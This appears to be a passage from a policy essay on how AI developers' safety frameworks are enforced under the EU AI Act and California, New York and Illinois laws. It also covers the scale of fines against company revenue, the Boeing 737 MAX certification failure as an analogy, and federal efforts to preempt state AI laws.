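Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

A company can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Meta still has the duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

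The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Under Article 101, it can fine a company that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code also leaves companies a good deal of discretion. Each signatory writes its own framework and proposes the level of risk at which it would stop. But it must justify those choices to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can decide that they do not satisfy Article 55.

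### A framework weakened a week before release

Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release any model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory needs another month, but a rival is about to launch. A week before the company's release date, it deletes the requirement and then releases the model without the test.

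The table shows what would follow in December 2026 if the company met all the size thresholds, sold the model in the United States and Europe, and had signed the European code.

| Route | What follows |
|---|---|
| No law | Customers and campaigners can object, if they notice. |
| FTC Act | Probably nothing if the company announced the change. If it still tells customers that outsiders test every model, the FTC can seek an order. |
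| SB 53 | The company has 30 days from the change to publish the new framework and its reasons. Its report on the model must say how far outside evaluators were involved. The change itself brings no penalty. |
| RAISE Act | Nothing until January 2027. After that, much the same as in California, unless the new office writes stricter rules. |
| SB 315 | Nothing yet. An audit from 2028 would probably compare the company's conduct with the new framework. |
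| EU AI Act | Under the code, the company must send the AI Office the new framework within five business days. The Commission can ask whether the remaining tests are enough, require more, restrict the model or seek a fine. |

Under California law, if the company releases the model before editing its framework, it has failed to follow that framework and could owe up to $1 million. If it edits the framework first, it commits no violation, and the public may not see the new version until 23 days after the release.

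SB 53 sets some limits on such edits. The framework still has to cover the use of outside assessors, although a sentence promising to use them "where appropriate" might be enough. The attorney general could also argue that the company's published reasons for an edit were misleading if, for example, it wrote that the test had become unnecessary but its emails showed that it only wanted to beat a rival.

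A small change in the law, requiring companies to publish a weaker framework 30 days before it takes effect, would force this company to either run the test or postpone the release. It could still lower its standard for future models, but not for one that was about to fail. However, companies could not quickly drop a test that turned out to be useless, so the law would need an exception for changes that a regulator approves.

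Of these routes, only the European one might make the weaker framework itself unlawful, because the company can't change Article 55. The Commission would still have to decide that the remaining tests fell short, and the model would probably be on sale before it did.

### Fines and revenue

Anthropic's revenue averaged about $128,000 a minute in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company would bring in enough revenue to cover California's maximum penalty for one violation in about eight minutes, and New York's maximum for a repeat violation in about 23 minutes.

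If an early release raised revenue by just 1% for a month, a company of that size would gain about $57 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. Prosecutors may be able to charge several violations at once, and a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and exposes internal documents, so the company would face more than a single fine.

The lawsuit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000. California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement, which could make the total far larger. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models would probably matter more than either amount.

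Europe's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that would be about $2 billion. But the law uses revenue from the previous financial year, so the maximum lags behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. If a company's revenue has quadrupled since then, the maximum fine would be less than three days of its current revenue.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

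Strict rules and large penalties do not guarantee that anyone checks the work properly. Aviation, which Altman cited as an example of how AI could become safe, has also had one of the best-known failures of binding oversight.

No airline can fly a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate work to a manufacturer's employees. They act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX.

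Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and the software relied on a single sensor at a time. Two of Boeing's technical pilots misled the FAA about MCAS, as the company admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department. The FAA therefore left MCAS out of the report that set pilot training requirements.

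A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency still let the aircraft fly, and grounded it only after the second crash, once many other countries had done so.

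The House transportation committee found in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. It cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the employees who did the FAA's work said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing was formally subject to an outside standard and a penalty it could not waive, but it controlled much of the information and employed many of the people who judged its compliance, much as Vale chose the engineers who certified its dam.

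This is a serious warning for AI because the FAA had decades of experience and the power to ground aircraft. California's attorney general has no comparable technical staff and no power under SB 53 to approve a model before release. The AI company also writes the standard and runs most of the tests.

The case still gives little support to voluntary oversight. Without the FAA, Boeing would have certified all of its own work, and no regulator could have grounded the aircraft for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the employees who act for it and outlawed interference with their work. Even after those reforms, a panel blew out of a newer 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. But American airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a passenger airliner crash that killed more than one person. The FAA delegated work throughout that period,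 so delegation need not make regulation useless.

### Slow rules and uninformed regulators

Legislators who support AI regulation admit that it is slow. On September 4, 2026, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development and let third parties verify it. They wrote in a letter, quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), that AI was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action". They added that they did not want the agreement to replace legislation.

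New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect 18 months later. AI companies release several generations of models in that time, so a law that specifies tests in detail could be out of date before it applies. This is the best argument for letting companies write and revise their own frameworks, and it explains why the state laws give them so much freedom.

But a law can apply to a technology without describing it. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack, using general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Such laws adapt well to new facts, but a company can't be sure in advance what they require, and courts may take years to decide.

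Regulators also know less about AI models than the companies do. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which has far more experience with fires and earthquakes than with AI. An agency that lacks the expertise to test a company's explanation may accept it.

Employees can help close the gap. SB 53 forbids a developer from retaliating against staff responsible for managing safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators, so the law may offer little protection to an employee who speaks frankly to METR, which is better equipped than most state officials to understand the problem.

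Companies can also influence the rules. California legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has since endorsed the three states' shared model as the basis for a national standard.

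Regulatory capture is a real danger, but a company already controls its voluntary commitments without having to capture anyone. Several regulators are also harder to capture than one. OpenAI now has to answer nine state attorneys general, the FTC and the European Commission, and it cannot count on them all to share the same political sympathies or be equally easy to persuade.

### Federal displacement of state law

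Congress could remove many of those regulators with a single law. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules failed in the Senate in 2025, but the Trump administration kept trying to limit them. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

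Federal pressure can stop a state AI law without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53, and the bill died there. The Republican who wrote it, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In July 2026, as its inquiry into AI companies was starting, the FTC also sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly displaces state AI laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such authority. As Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes, neither the executive order nor the proposed statement is a statute.

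The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the core of the three state laws. On November 19, after her party won both houses of Congress, the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed that federal law displace only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

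Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at a debate in December that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a fair point about many AI laws, but it applies less to SB 53 and its successors, which closely resemble each other and reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In response to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

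*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's new version would also extend incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate on a bill, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. Until Congress acts, a developer that breaks its own framework answers mainly to California, and from January to New York and Illinois as well.
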